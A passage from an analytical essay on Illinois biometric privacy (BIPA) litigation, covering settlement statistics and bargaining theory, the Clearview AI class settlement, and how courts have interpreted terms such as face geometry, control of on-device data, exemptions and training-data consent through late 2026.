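| Duane Morris | state and federal | 2022 to 2025 | 1,356 |

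These figures are hard to reconcile. Only 296 of the 677 suits Harger counted were federal, fewer than the Chamber of Commerce had cited a year earlier, so her search of a legal database must have missed many. Legal Dive, citing data reported by the broadcaster NPR, puts the total since 2018 above 2,000. Fensom and colleagues left out state courts, where most time-clock suits stay, because no systematic data exist for those courts.

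The outcomes are even less certain. Of the 182 suits in the undated *Litigation Tracker*, 86 were still pending. Judges had dismissed 35 at the defendant's request, 23 had settled, and plaintiffs had dropped 12, two of them by agreement with the defendant. Settlements were only a third of the 70 suits that ended in one of these ways, but 27 of the 35 dismissals left the plaintiffs free to sue again. Harger found that 57 percent of 121 consumer cases ended in dismissal, but warned that some of these dismissals may reflect private settlements. The common claim that most BIPA cases settle is therefore safe only for cases that survive the early motions.

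Few of the surviving cases go to trial. BIPA has produced more than 100 known settlements and one verdict. For comparison, Global Legal Post's *Vast majority of US class action cases never go to trial* reports 1,788 settlements and 109 trials among federal class actions of all kinds between 2023 and 2025, or about 16 settlements per trial. No published count shows how many cases settle at each stage, but Facebook settled after losing an appeal on class certification and BNSF after a verdict.

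The best evidence on settlement amounts is *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action Settlements* (2024), a study by the consultancy Edgeworth Economics, published in Bloomberg Law, of more than 100 settlements reached after Rosenbach. The median settlement was $900 per class member in workplace cases and $207 in other cases, most of which involved customers. The median class had 777 members in workplace cases and 63,450 in the others. At $1,000 per member, classes of those sizes could claim $777,000 and about $63 million, so workers may get more per person partly because their employer can afford the full sum. Consumer cases also tend to involve face software, which gives companies more room to argue that the law does not apply.

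Other averages measure different things. Bradley's sample averaged $440, with a range from $21 to $1,000. Harger's consumer settlements averaged $506, more than twice the Edgeworth median, but she counted only what claimants received. Court documents she cites put the typical claims rate at 9 percent, and claimants often share the money left by people who don't file. Two consumer settlements from 2025 listed by Squire Patton Boggs paid less per class member. One paid $47.5 million to a class of at least 150,000 people, or no more than $317 each. The other paid $8.75 million over the faces and voices of about 660,000 students, or about $13 each.

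Nine of the 15 settlements that Bradley reviewed required changes in conduct as well as payment. The companies promised to do what BIPA already required, such as obtaining written releases. Such promises may improve compliance at the company that makes them, but other companies cannot learn from them whether the law covers their own software.

### Settlement amounts after the 2026 ruling

In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit applied the one-recovery limit to older cases. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) then reported that experts expected settlement values to fall, and the law firm Benesch predicted lower settlements and more trials.

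Too few figures are available to confirm either prediction. The $964 that ITS workers can expect is close to the earlier workplace median, but the parties may have agreed on it before April. The yearly totals are also weak evidence. According to Legal Newsline, Duane Morris counted just over $206 million in BIPA settlements in 2024 and $136.6 million in 2025, both before the ruling. BNSF's $75 million alone would account for that drop if the firm included it in the 2024 total. The decline in new suits is much clearer, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, or 65 percent. Duane Morris attributes the decline largely to the 2024 amendment.

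Settlement amounts seem more likely to fall modestly than to collapse. The Edgeworth study in Bloomberg Law found that the average workplace settlement rose 25 percent, from $838 per person before Cothron to $1,049 after it. Cothron multiplied some companies' theoretical damages by several hundred, yet most settlements stayed near $1,000, the statutory damages for a single negligent violation. If per-scan counting added only about $200 per person, settlements should not fall by much more than that without it.

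Benesch's prediction of more trials is harder to judge. In the simple model, a smaller J makes settlement easier. But if companies settled because they feared ruin, those that can now survive a loss may be more willing to go to trial. Defence lawyers made similar predictions after the BNSF deal. One told Bloomberg Law, in *BNSF Deal Suggests More Privacy Cases Going to Trial in Illinois*, that some clients and their insurers were ready to reject settlement offers. In April 2025, Ferrero could still find only one BIPA trial.

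### Who pays for a precedent

The bargaining model includes only what the two parties gain or lose, but a ruling would also help other people. In *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979), Landes and Posner pointed out that a court both resolves a dispute and produces a rule. The parties benefit from the resolution, but the rule is a public good, since everyone with the same question can use it without paying. Landes and Posner therefore doubted that private judges working for fees would produce many precedents. A judge who explained a decision would help strangers and rival judges for free, and clear rules might even reduce the number of disputes that private judges were hired to resolve.

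A company that litigates until a court rules pays for a benefit that goes mostly to other companies. Suppose 500 companies use software that marks facial landmarks (points such as the corners of the eyes), and a ruling on whether BIPA covers those landmarks would save each company $100,000 in legal advice. The ruling would be worth $50 million in total, but a company that had to spend an extra $1 million to get it would gain only $100,000, so it would settle. The plaintiff's lawyers also have no reason to pay for the ruling unless they plan to bring many similar cases.

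Some parties do expect many similar cases. Kronos, which supplied time clocks to many employers, paid $15.3 million in 2022 to settle with those employers' workers, according to Fensom and colleagues. Such a company would benefit more than most from a favourable ruling, but an unfavourable one could lead it to lose dozens of later cases. It therefore has reason to settle its weak cases and fight its strong ones. Matthew Wolfe, a defence lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that a company that had tried to comply and "missed something small" might make a good test case. Plaintiffs' firms can also settle their weak cases and fight their strong ones.

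George Priest and Benjamin Klein examined the effect of such choices in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In their model, each side estimates, with some error, how a court would rule. If an employer plainly has no releases, both sides see that it will lose and settle. If it plainly has them, the plaintiff gives up or accepts very little. The cases left for trial are close enough that honest estimates differ. When both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs should win about half of these trials, whatever share of all disputes they deserve to win. So the plaintiffs' victory over BNSF, or a run of such victories, would not show how many BIPA suits have merit.

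This model also implies that unclear law should lead to more trials, because it gives the parties more to disagree about. Under BIPA, though, the parties have mostly fought over unclear law at the cheaper stages. A motion to dismiss requires lawyers and a few months, and a judge can use it to decide a purely legal question, such as whether a plaintiff has to show harm. Deciding whether a program's output can identify someone may require documents, experts and years of work, and by then both sides have strong reasons to settle. *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (Yew and Xiang, 2022) found that most companies settled before courts could rule on such technical details.

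### Fiss's case against settlement

The legal scholar Owen Fiss objected to this loss of public rulings in *Against Settlement* (1984), when many judges and lawyers were promoting settlement as a cure for crowded courts. He compared settlement to plea bargaining. A poor plaintiff may accept too little because they need the money immediately, so the outcome depends on wealth as well as on the merits. The people who agree to a deal may be speaking for a group that never consented. If the parties later disagree about what the deal requires, the judge has no trial record to work from. Fiss's main point was that courts exist to interpret and enforce public values, such as those in a constitution or a statute, and not only to end disputes, so a settlement can end a case without achieving justice.

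Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer replied in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that Fiss treated justice as something people receive from the government. They thought people more often find it by repairing their relationships, with help from a community or a religious tradition. Carrie Menkel-Meadow defended settlement in some cases in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995), arguing that a dispute belongs first to the people in it. The parties may want an apology or a new arrangement that no court could order, and she saw no reason to make them keep litigating so that a court could set a rule for others.

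Neither reply fits a BIPA class action very closely. An app and its millions of users have little relationship to repair, and most class members neither chose to sue nor approved the terms. Facebook's settlement partly supports Menkel-Meadow's point about remedies, since the company agreed to delete templates as well as pay. The imbalance of wealth that Fiss describes can also favor the plaintiffs, because a small employer may have less money for the case than the law firm suing it.

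A more practical reply is that the public needs only a few judgments on each question. After Rosenbach, the public would learn nothing new from a thousand trials over missing fingerprint releases. This reply works well for time clocks but less well for face and voice software, where there are fewer cases and each settlement may remove one of the few chances for a ruling.

### Clearview AI

A settlement with Clearview AI raised most of Fiss's objections. The company has copied billions of photos from public websites and turned the faces in them into biometric templates. A customer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other photos of that person, often with clues to their name, friends and politics. After The New York Times exposed the business in January 2020, people sued in Illinois and New York, and a judicial panel sent eleven of the cases to one federal judge in Chicago.

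The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview separately in Illinois state court, seeking a change in conduct instead of damages. Under the May 2022 settlement, the court permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with BIPA. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out and agreed to stop selling to the state's police for five years. Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors.

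The federal plaintiffs wanted money, but a retired judge who mediated the talks said Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. In 2023 the parties agreed instead that the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in the company if it went public or was sold. With Clearview valued at about $225 million in January 2024, the stake was worth $51.75 million. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake, or demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval, if he did so by 30 September 2027. Clearview accepted no new limits on its conduct.

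None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the Clearview AI settlement. The lead lawyers replaced them with four others, and the trial judge approved the deal in March 2025. Two class members, represented by the advocacy group Public Citizen, appealed. Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* argues that the deal required class members to endorse the activity they had sued over, possibly for no money. A bipartisan group of states supported the appeal and asked for at least a nationwide right to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

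On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval in *In re Clearview AI* (2026), for a narrower reason than the objectors had hoped. The court accepted that a fair settlement could leave Clearview's conduct unchanged. Only Illinois residents had BIPA claims, and the ACLU had already won them some protection. Residents of California, New York and Virginia had claims under their own states' laws, but none specifically about biometric data. People from the remaining states relied on unjust enrichment, a doctrine for recovering money that someone gained unfairly. The objectors could not name a biometric class action in which that claim had led to a court order to stop the defendant's conduct. Winning such an order would almost certainly have required a trial, which might have used up Clearview's assets before it paid anyone.

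The court also accepted the stake, despite the objection that it turned victims into shareholders who would profit from further surveillance. Without the settlement, there was a substantial risk of bankruptcy, and the class might have recovered little or nothing. The court found the estimated value in line with earlier BIPA settlements, including those of Facebook, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. Earlier settlements thus help judges decide what amount is fair, even though they do not resolve what the law means.

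The deal failed because of how it divided the money. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Suppose 10,000 people from Illinois and 100,000 from states without special claims divide $50 million. The Illinois members would get $2,500 each and the others $250. If the others had two shares each, they would get $333 and the Illinois members $1,667. Every dollar one group gains comes from the other, but all the representatives who approved the deal belonged to one of the favoured groups, and no lawyer acted only for the people with one share. The court held that nobody could tell whether the ratio was fair unless the disadvantaged group had its own representative and lawyer in the negotiations.

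This partly answers Fiss's objection about consent, but not his main objection. The court interpreted the federal rule on class actions and said little about what BIPA requires of a company that scans public photographs. Its reasoning on the privacy claims from outside Illinois is also somewhat circular. The court gave them little weight because they were "unpled and untested", which made it reasonable to give them up for little. But if plaintiffs always settle such claims for that reason, no court will ever test them.

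The Seventh Circuit sent the case back to the trial judge and left the parties free to negotiate different terms. If they propose a similar deal, she will have to examine Clearview's revenue herself and consider why all eight original representatives were replaced. For now, the class's claims are pending again, and the ACLU's settlement remains in force.

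## Which terms of the law the courts have defined

Yew and Xiang concluded in 2022 that most companies sued over face software had settled before a court could clarify BIPA's technical terms. They based this on a close reading of the leading cases, not on a count of outcomes. Courts have since interpreted several of the terms, so readers can now check the claim term by term.

Only the Illinois Supreme Court can settle what the law's terms mean. Federal appeals courts predict how it would rule, and a trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges.

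### What counts as a scan of face geometry

BIPA covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but does not define the phrase. Face software produces two main kinds of data that might qualify: facial landmarks and face templates.

Some programs mark only five landmarks on a face, and others mark more than 90. An app that draws sunglasses on a live video uses landmarks to find the eyes but does not need to identify the person. Five landmarks give ten coordinates, which change whenever the person turns or smiles.

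A face template is usually a longer list of numbers, computed so that two photos of the same person give similar lists even from different angles. Apple's Photos app uses 128 numbers, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). To decide whether two photos show the same person, software of this kind typically measures the distance between their lists, a and b:

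distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₂₈ − b₁₂₈)²)

If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the software groups the photos together.

Neither facial landmarks nor face templates fit BIPA's wording neatly. Landmarks are clearly geometry because they record positions on a face, but a company that uses them can deny that they identify anyone, since a handful of landmarks cannot distinguish one person from many others. A template can identify a person, but a company that uses templates can deny that they are geometry, because the numbers in a template usually come from a neural network (a program that has learned patterns from many examples) and don't have to match any length or angle on the face.

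Yew and Xiang found that courts up to 2022 had treated both as scans of face geometry. They pointed out that face-blurring software meant to protect privacy may first have to locate landmarks, so a company might need written consent from everyone in a photo before hiding their faces.

Two settlements ended this argument early. The photo-printing company Shutterfly said its face grouping was anonymous because it sorted similar faces together without trying to identify them. It settled for $6.75 million before a judge addressed the point. TikTok, which also settled, said its landmarks only located facial features and helped estimate demographic traits, and could not identify anyone. If TikTok described its software correctly, it had the stronger argument, because locating facial features doesn't require telling people apart, as grouping photos by person does.

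Later rulings have not gone much further. In Hartman v. Meta (2024), a case about filters that change how a user's face looks on screen, Meta said its software only estimated where parts of the face were. Ferrero reports that the judge thought the evidence might prove Meta right, but let the claim continue because such an estimate could plausibly identify someone. Another federal judge did set one limit in Martell v. X Corp. (2024). The social network X had turned uploaded photos into short codes to find copies of the same image. The judge dismissed the claim because comparing whole images does not imply that anyone measured a face.

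### Whether the data must be able to identify someone

Yew and Xiang also wrote that courts had not seriously considered whether face data could identify anyone. The Ninth Circuit did so two years later, in Zellmer v. Meta (June 2024).

Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends had uploaded photos of him. He said Facebook had made a "face signature", a string of numbers representing his face, without his consent. His main argument was that a fingerprint or face scan is a biometric identifier under BIPA whether or not it can identify anyone. The statute defines biometric information as data "used to identify an individual", but its definition of a biometric identifier does not include those words.

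The Ninth Circuit disagreed and upheld a judgment for Meta. It reasoned that "identifier" ordinarily means something that identifies, and that every item on BIPA's list, from fingerprints to iris scans, is unique to a person. It also thought Zellmer's reading would force Meta to abandon important services or face endless liability. Nobody could determine a person's identity from a face signature. Zellmer had evidence that the signatures could predict age and gender, but the court held that these do not identify a person.

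Earlier in 2024, two federal judges in Illinois had found no such requirement in the text, and the Illinois Supreme Court could still agree with them. Ferrero notes that the Illinois court followed BIPA's literal wording in Cothron despite the enormous damages that might result, whereas the Ninth Circuit looked past the definition partly because of the consequences for Meta. But the Ninth Circuit's point about the list is a good one, since it relies on the statute's own examples, not on sympathy for the defendant.

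If the data must be able to identify someone, courts also have to decide who must be able to make the identification. A template is a list of numbers that identifies a person when someone can compare it with another template that has a name attached, so the same template might identify a customer to one company but not to another.

Several trial judges have required that the company that collected the data be able to identify people from it itself. In Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy (2022), customers sued over a system for taking passport photos. Their first complaint failed because they had not alleged that CVS had their names or addresses. The judge let the case proceed after they added that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a terminal before the scan. A judge also allowed a 2024 suit by delivery drivers against the camera maker Arlo to proceed, because the drivers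 described how Arlo could identify people from its scans.

Ferrero argues that it should be enough if anyone could link a template to a person. Otherwise a company with no names could collect millions of strangers' templates and pass them to a data broker that has the names, and those strangers would have no claim against the company. Her rule could be hard to apply, because one company's template is generally useless to another unless both use the same face software, so a court might need expert evidence about systems that neither party owns. Still, it fits the statute better than the narrower rule, because BIPA's list of identifiers covers data such as fingerprints regardless of whether a company also knows the names.

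### Possessing and collecting data on someone else's device

BIPA requires a company "in possession of" biometric data to publish a retention policy, and a company that collects, captures or otherwise obtains such data to get consent. Both duties clearly apply to an employer that keeps fingerprints on its own server. Judges disagreed about companies whose software makes face templates on a customer's own phone.

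In Hazlitt v. Apple (2021), a federal judge in southern Illinois let users sue over the Photos app, which groups pictures by face. Apple said the face templates never left the phone, which, according to Yew and Xiang, engineers generally regard as good for privacy. But the users alleged that they could not delete the templates or turn the feature off, and that only Apple could access the templates. The judge thought this amounted to "complete and exclusive control".

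An Illinois appeals court took a narrower view in Barnett v. Apple (2022), a case about Touch ID and Face ID, which unlock a device with the owner's fingerprint or face. The court said the plaintiffs' argument "equates the product with the company", since users captured the data themselves with Apple's tool. Users could also switch the features off and delete the data. In Bhavilai v. Microsoft (2024), a federal judge similarly held that controlling face-scanning software in Windows is different from controlling the scans people make with it.

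The Seventh Circuit chose the narrower view on 7 August 2026 in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*. Samsung's Gallery app automatically makes a template of each face it detects in a saved photo and groups matching photos together. The court began with the ordinary meaning of possession. In a case about another law, the Illinois Supreme Court had defined this as having control of something or holding it at one's disposal. In Cothron, the Illinois court had said that BIPA's verbs for collecting data "all mean to gain control". The Seventh Circuit concluded that both duties require some degree of control over the data.

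The users had not alleged facts showing such control. Their complaint did not describe Samsung accessing, changing or using the templates. They pointed out that people could back up photos to Samsung's cloud servers, but the court would not assume that the templates were backed up too. Samsung's statement in its privacy policy that it "may collect" biometrics was not enough either.

The court compared the app to a camera lucida, a drawing aid that uses a prism to make a person's image appear on paper so that the user can trace it. An artist who traces several portraits and keeps them in a folder has used the device to capture the sitters' features, but the company that made the prism has no control over the folder.

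The comparison explains why making a tool differs from holding what it produces, but it leaves out how the app works. An artist decides to draw each portrait, whereas the Gallery app makes templates automatically, and the users alleged they could not turn this off. The Barnett court had relied partly on the user's ability to disable the feature, so the Seventh Circuit went further than the state ruling it cited. The people in the photos may never have chosen the phone or the app. On the other hand, legislators passed BIPA after a bankrupt company tried to sell its customers' fingerprints, which a company without access to the data could not do.

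The court acknowledged that customers often cannot know how a company's software works before discovery, but said that they can learn a good deal from patents and other public documents, and that they must still state a plausible claim. This could be a serious obstacle for people suing over software when its maker publishes little about how it works.

Samsung had won on the question of control, so the court only assumed, in a footnote, that the templates were biometric identifiers or information. The Seventh Circuit therefore hasn't decided whether BIPA covers templates that companies store on their own servers. The law firm Mayer Brown says in *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) that such companies will probably need a different defence from Samsung's.

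### Apple's encrypted templates and Hyundai's driver camera

The Samsung ruling did not end Doe v. Apple, the Photos case that began as Hazlitt. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel had certified three classes on 5 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). The Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal on 30 July, eight days before it ruled for Samsung.

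Unlike Samsung, Apple has synced photos and related data between a user's devices since 2017 through iCloud, its online storage service. The plaintiffs say the face data ends up on Apple's servers. At a hearing in August, Apple argued that this could not break the law because the data is fully encrypted after it leaves the device (Swift, 2026, *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case*). Young adds that Apple says it cannot access the templates, does not decrypt the names users give their albums, and does not know who appears in them.

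On 30 September Rosenstengel rejected the encryption argument. According to Rijo, she considered Apple's ability to lock, move or delete the synced data enough to establish control. Similarly, a storage company can move or destroy a customer's locked safe without being able to see inside. Her reading fits the dictionary definition the Seventh Circuit used, which includes holding something at one's disposal. But the Seventh Circuit had also stressed that Samsung could not access, modify or use the data, and an appeals court could decide that control requires being able to read the data.

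Apple did win on "face crops", the small pictures of faces that the app cuts out of larger photos. One of the three classes relied only on these, and the judge decertified it. That result is consistent with BIPA's exclusion of photographs.

Neither side disputes that Apple had no retention policy for the app's face data and never asked Illinois users for written consent. But Rosenstengel refused to find Apple liable before trial because three questions of fact remained: whether the templates count as face geometry under BIPA, whether they could reveal who someone is, and whether Apple controls templates that never leave a user's device. After the Samsung ruling, the plaintiffs may struggle with the third question unless they can prove that Apple has access to the templates.

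A jury may now have to answer the questions that Shutterfly and TikTok settled to avoid, but its verdict would decide them only for Apple. Other companies would learn more from an appeal over the judge's instructions to the jury.

The appeal over Hyundai's driver camera could also have clarified what "control" means. Kathleen deGrasse sued over a system that watches the driver and warns when attention drifts. According to Judge Matthew Kennelly's opinion in *deGrasse v. Hyundai Motor America*, she said dealers and police could retrieve the data by cable or through BlueLink, the car's online service. Kennelly dismissed the case in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Hyundai Defeats Privacy Suit Over Driver Alertness System Data* (2025) explains that she had not alleged that Hyundai itself could access the data or had tried to.

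The Seventh Circuit heard her appeal on 11 February 2026. The judges seemed doubtful that Hyundai controlled the data, but one suggested that the Illinois Supreme Court might need to answer the question, according to *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row* (Bott, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December. The Samsung ruling makes a win for Hyundai more likely, although deGrasse described two ways to get data out of the car, while Samsung's users gave no plausible reason to think the templates ever left their phones. A decision could establish whether a company controls data that its dealers could retrieve but that it has never sought.

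### Photographs used to train face recognition

In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of one million photos with measurements of the faces in them. A study had found that commercial software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women most often, and IBM wanted to help researchers build systems that worked equally well for everyone. IBM took the photos from a collection of about 99 million photos on Flickr that the photographers had allowed others to reuse. Some of the people pictured sued IBM for measuring their faces without consent. They also sued Microsoft and Amazon, which they said had used the set to train face recognition.

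The federal court in Washington state rejected Microsoft and Amazon's argument that the duty to get consent could not apply to people with whom they had no relationship. BIPA covers a company that "otherwise obtains" biometric data, and the court read this to include getting it from another company's dataset. The court in the IBM case also let the claims about consent proceed. The Flickr licences did not meet the consent requirement, because they gave the photographer's permission and BIPA requires permission from the person whose face is shown.

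Yew and Xiang asked what a company could reasonably do to find the people in such photos and get their consent. Using a million faces could require close to a million signed releases, many from unidentified people. Taken literally, the rulings would prohibit training face recognition on most public photo collections that include people from Illinois. But all three were early rulings that took the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

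The court in Washington reached opposite results in claims against Microsoft and Amazon under BIPA's ban on profiting from biometric data. It dismissed the claim against Microsoft because the plaintiffs had not shown that Microsoft shared biometric data through its products, and better software was not enough. It let the claim against Amazon continue, on the theory that the data was "so incorporated into Amazon's product" that selling the product spread the data. The court in an earlier case against Motorola Solutions had reasoned similarly about a searchable database of police mugshots.

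Yew and Xiang found the Amazon decision hard to reconcile with the Microsoft one, because Amazon had more likely used the photos only for training, as Microsoft had. Motorola's customers, by contrast, probably searched the plaintiffs' own face data each time they used the product. Yew and Xiang argued that courts should consider how much the data contributed to building the software, and not only whether the finished product gives anyone access to it. They did not conclude that Amazon and Microsoft should both have won.

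The proposal to count training as profiting would make companies more careful about where training data comes from, but it fits poorly with the rest of the statute. Consent does not lift the ban on profiting, so under the proposal a company could not sell face recognition trained on Illinois residents' templates even if all of them had signed a release. The court in the Microsoft case said BIPA "was not intended to stop all use of biometric technology". It read the ban more narrowly, as stopping companies from trading in the data itself, and that reading would not block such sales.

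No appeals court resolved the disagreement, and Amazon and Microsoft later won on the separate question of where their conduct took place. Later plaintiffs and defendants can therefore still cite either early interpretation of the profit ban.

### Exemptions for health care and finance

The Illinois Supreme Court has interpreted one of BIPA's exemptions. The exemption has two parts, joined by "or". The first covers data taken from a patient in a health care setting. The second covers data that an organisation gathers, keeps or uses for medical treatment, for billing or for running its health services "under" HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of medical records.

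In Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital (2023), nurses sued because they had to scan a fingerprint before giving care or taking out medicines. They argued that BIPA's health care exemption should cover only patients, because HIPAA protects patients' information. The court held that the part of the exemption after "or" depends on what the data is for, not on whose it is. A nurse's fingerprint can therefore be exempt if the hospital uses it for treatment. Ferrero thinks the nurses had the better reading, and cites an estimate that a tenth of Illinois workers lost BIPA's protection as a result of the ruling. If she is right that HIPAA covers only patients' information, neither law protects nurses whose data is exempt.

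Sellers of glasses then tried to use the exemption for online tools that show customers how frames would look on them. Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses meant to relieve eye strain from screens, was sued in both state and federal court. In state court it relied on the exemption's words about patients, but an Illinois appeals court rejected that defence in *Marino v. Gunnar Optiks LLC* (Mikva, 2024). The law firm Quarles explains in *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption* that the court did so because an online shop is not a health care setting. In federal court Gunnar relied on the words about treatment, and the trial judge dismissed the case.

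The Seventh Circuit revived the lawsuit on 10 July 2026 in *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*. Judge Frank Easterbrook saw three problems with the dismissal. The trial judge had accepted without evidence that the glasses relieve eye strain. Even if they do, Gunnar had collected the face data to show how the glasses would look, and "better-appearing glasses are not medical treatment". The exemption also refers to health care "under" HIPAA, which suggests that a company must comply with HIPAA to qualify for the exemption, and the complaint did not show whether Gunnar did.

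The court said it was not resolving any of these points as a matter of law. Evidence might show, for instance, that the tool helped prescription glasses fit better. Quarles describes the decision as narrowing the exemption, which is fair to its tone, but the ruling mainly means that a company in Gunnar's position will have to prove its defence.

On 28 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit gave a firmer answer on BIPA's exemption for financial institutions, holding in *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026) that Nuance was exempt. The stockbroker Charles Schwab uses a Nuance system to identify telephone customers by their voices. Schwab is itself exempt because federal privacy rules for finance already apply to it. Norma Cisneros, a Schwab customer, sued Nuance instead.

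The court concluded that Nuance counts as a financial institution under BIPA when it checks the identity of Schwab's customers. BIPA borrows its definition of a financial institution from a federal law, which includes businesses engaged in activities that the Federal Reserve considers closely related to banking. The Federal Reserve's list of those activities includes checking the identity of people who make transactions. The same reasoning would not obviously protect a company that supplied voice recognition to a restaurant.

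The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware and neighbouring states, had already reached this result in a case against Amazon's cloud business. Easterbrook wrote that creating a conflict between federal appeals courts over Illinois law was "not an attractive prospect". Two appeals courts now agree, but the Illinois Supreme Court does not have to follow either. Because Nuance was exempt, Easterbrook's court did not need to decide whether Nuance's mathematical model of a customer's voice is a voiceprint.

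### Classes still waiting for an answer

A lawsuit over Amazon's virtual try-on tool may eventually produce a ruling on facial landmarks. Shoppers use the tool to see lipstick or glasses on live video or a photo of their own face, and the software analyses the face to work out where to place the product. In December 2025 the Seventh Circuit upheld certification of a class of everyone who had used the tool in Illinois since September 2016 (*Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc*, opinion by Judge Michael Scudder).

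Class members have enough in common if the same evidence can answer the main questions for all of them. Two of those questions are whether the face data is biometric, and whether Amazon collected or possessed it. Scudder noted that both might require expert evidence about the software. He answered neither, because the appeal concerned only whether the shoppers could sue together.

Amazon objected that each shopper would have to prove where they were when they used the tool. Both sides agreed that BIPA applies only to violations in Illinois, and the court assumed for the appeal that location is part of each person's claim. The court thought this was manageable because billing addresses and internet records could show that many shoppers were in the state, and others could give sworn statements. It did not have to decide which events must happen in Illinois if a shopper is in Chicago and the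 company's servers are elsewhere. Microsoft and Amazon had won the training-data cases on a similar issue.

The court denied Amazon a rehearing on 6 March 2026 (*Svoboda v. Amazon.com*, 2026). Amazon then said it would ask the US Supreme Court to review the class certification, according to Mealey's *Amazon Pledges To Seek High Court Review Of Class Certification* (2026). That review would concern the federal rules for class actions and would be unlikely to define any term in BIPA.

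The Samsung ruling has since given Amazon another possible defence. As Scudder described the tool, Amazon sends product information to the shopper's phone, which draws the product on their face. If the face data never leaves the phone, Amazon can argue that it does not control the data. Gunnar's tool, by contrast, sent face data to the company.

A case about Apple's voice assistant, Siri, could lead a court to define "voiceprint". An Illinois state court certified a class of residents who had used Siri since September 2014, which Apple estimated at 2.6 to 3.9 million people, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026). The plaintiffs say Apple stored "biometric feature vectors" or voiceprints. The court's certification of the class did not settle whether these vectors, which are lists of numbers, are voiceprints under BIPA.

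### Where each term stands

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Settled" means that the Illinois Supreme Court has ruled.

| Term or question | Status | Court and stage |
|---|---|---|
| "Aggrieved": must a plaintiff show a loss? | Settled: no | Illinois Supreme Court, 2019, early appeal |
| When a claim arises | Settled: with every scan | Illinois Supreme Court, 2023, early appeal |
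| Health exemption for staff data | Settled: can apply to staff as well as patients | Illinois Supreme Court, 2023, early appeal |
| One recovery per person in older cases | Yes in the Seventh Circuit's federal courts; open in state courts | Seventh Circuit, 2026, early appeal |
| "Possess" and "collect" | Both require control; the state appeals court took a similar view | Illinois appeals court, 2022, and Seventh Circuit, 2026, after dismissal |
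| Control of encrypted data on a company's servers | Enough control, according to one judge | Federal trial court, 2026, summary judgment |
| Financial exemption for vendors | Applies when they check customers' identities | Third and Seventh Circuits, 2026, before trial |
| Health exemption for virtual try-on | An online shop is not a health care setting; the rest is open | Illinois appeals court, 2024, and Seventh Circuit, 2026, early rulings |
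| Must an identifier be able to identify someone? | Disputed: the Ninth Circuit says yes, some Illinois judges say no | Ninth Circuit, 2024, summary judgment |
| Who must be able to identify the person? | Several judges say the collecting company; no appeals ruling | Federal trial courts, motions to dismiss |
| Are face templates "face geometry"? | Assumed in the Samsung case; a question of fact in Apple's | Federal trial court, 2026, summary judgment |
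| Are landmarks "face geometry"? | Not decided on evidence | Federal trial courts, motions to dismiss |
| Consent for public photos used in training | Required, according to early rulings | Federal trial courts, motions to dismiss |
| Is training a way to "profit" from the data? | Disputed | Federal trial court, motions to dismiss |
| "Voiceprint" in the Siri case | Not reached | Illinois trial court, class certified |
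| "Reasonable standard of care" | Apparently never reached on appeal | None known |

Yew and Xiang's finding still holds for the terms that describe the technology, but it is out of date for the exemptions and for control of data on a user's device, where appeals courts have since ruled. Judges have mostly decided questions that required only the statute and the complaint, such as who may sue, when a claim arises and which businesses are exempt. With Zellmer as the main exception, they have rarely decided what a particular program's output can reveal about a person, because that takes evidence and most cases end before anyone presents it.

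The rules on appeals also affect which terms courts define. A plaintiff can appeal as soon as a judge dismisses the case, but a company that fails to get a case dismissed usually has to wait for a final judgment, and it often settles before then. The Zellmer, Barnett, Samsung, Cisneros and Gunnar appeals all came after the company had won in the trial court, and the appeals court sided with the plaintiff only in Gunnar. As a result, companies have learned more from recent appeals about when BIPA does not apply to their software than about what they must do when it does.

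## How companies act while their duties are unclear

Fear of a lawsuit may lead companies to protect people's face and fingerprint data even where courts have left parts of BIPA undefined, in which case the gaps may not matter much. Several companies did change their conduct. For example, Sony kept a robot dog out of Illinois, Facebook deleted more than a billion face templates, and employers began handing out consent forms. But a company guessing at its duties may do more than the law requires, do less, or leave the market.

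### When a vague duty produces too much care or too little

Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) explains when each of these errors is likely. They wrote it for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and published an article on the same subject the next year, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

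In their model, a company chooses how far to take a profitable activity that harms other people, such as running trains that throw sparks onto farmland. Call that amount x, and the company's gain from it B(x). A court decides afterwards how much was too much. When the company chooses, it knows only the chance, F(x), that a court will hold it liable, and this chance rises gradually with x. In the version closest to statutory damages, a company that loses pays a fixed sum K whatever it did, so it expects to make:

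B(x) − K × F(x)

With ordinary damages, a more careful company also owes less if it loses. With a fixed sum, care helps only by reducing the chance of losing. The company will therefore take the right amount of care only if:

K = added harm ÷ added chance of liability

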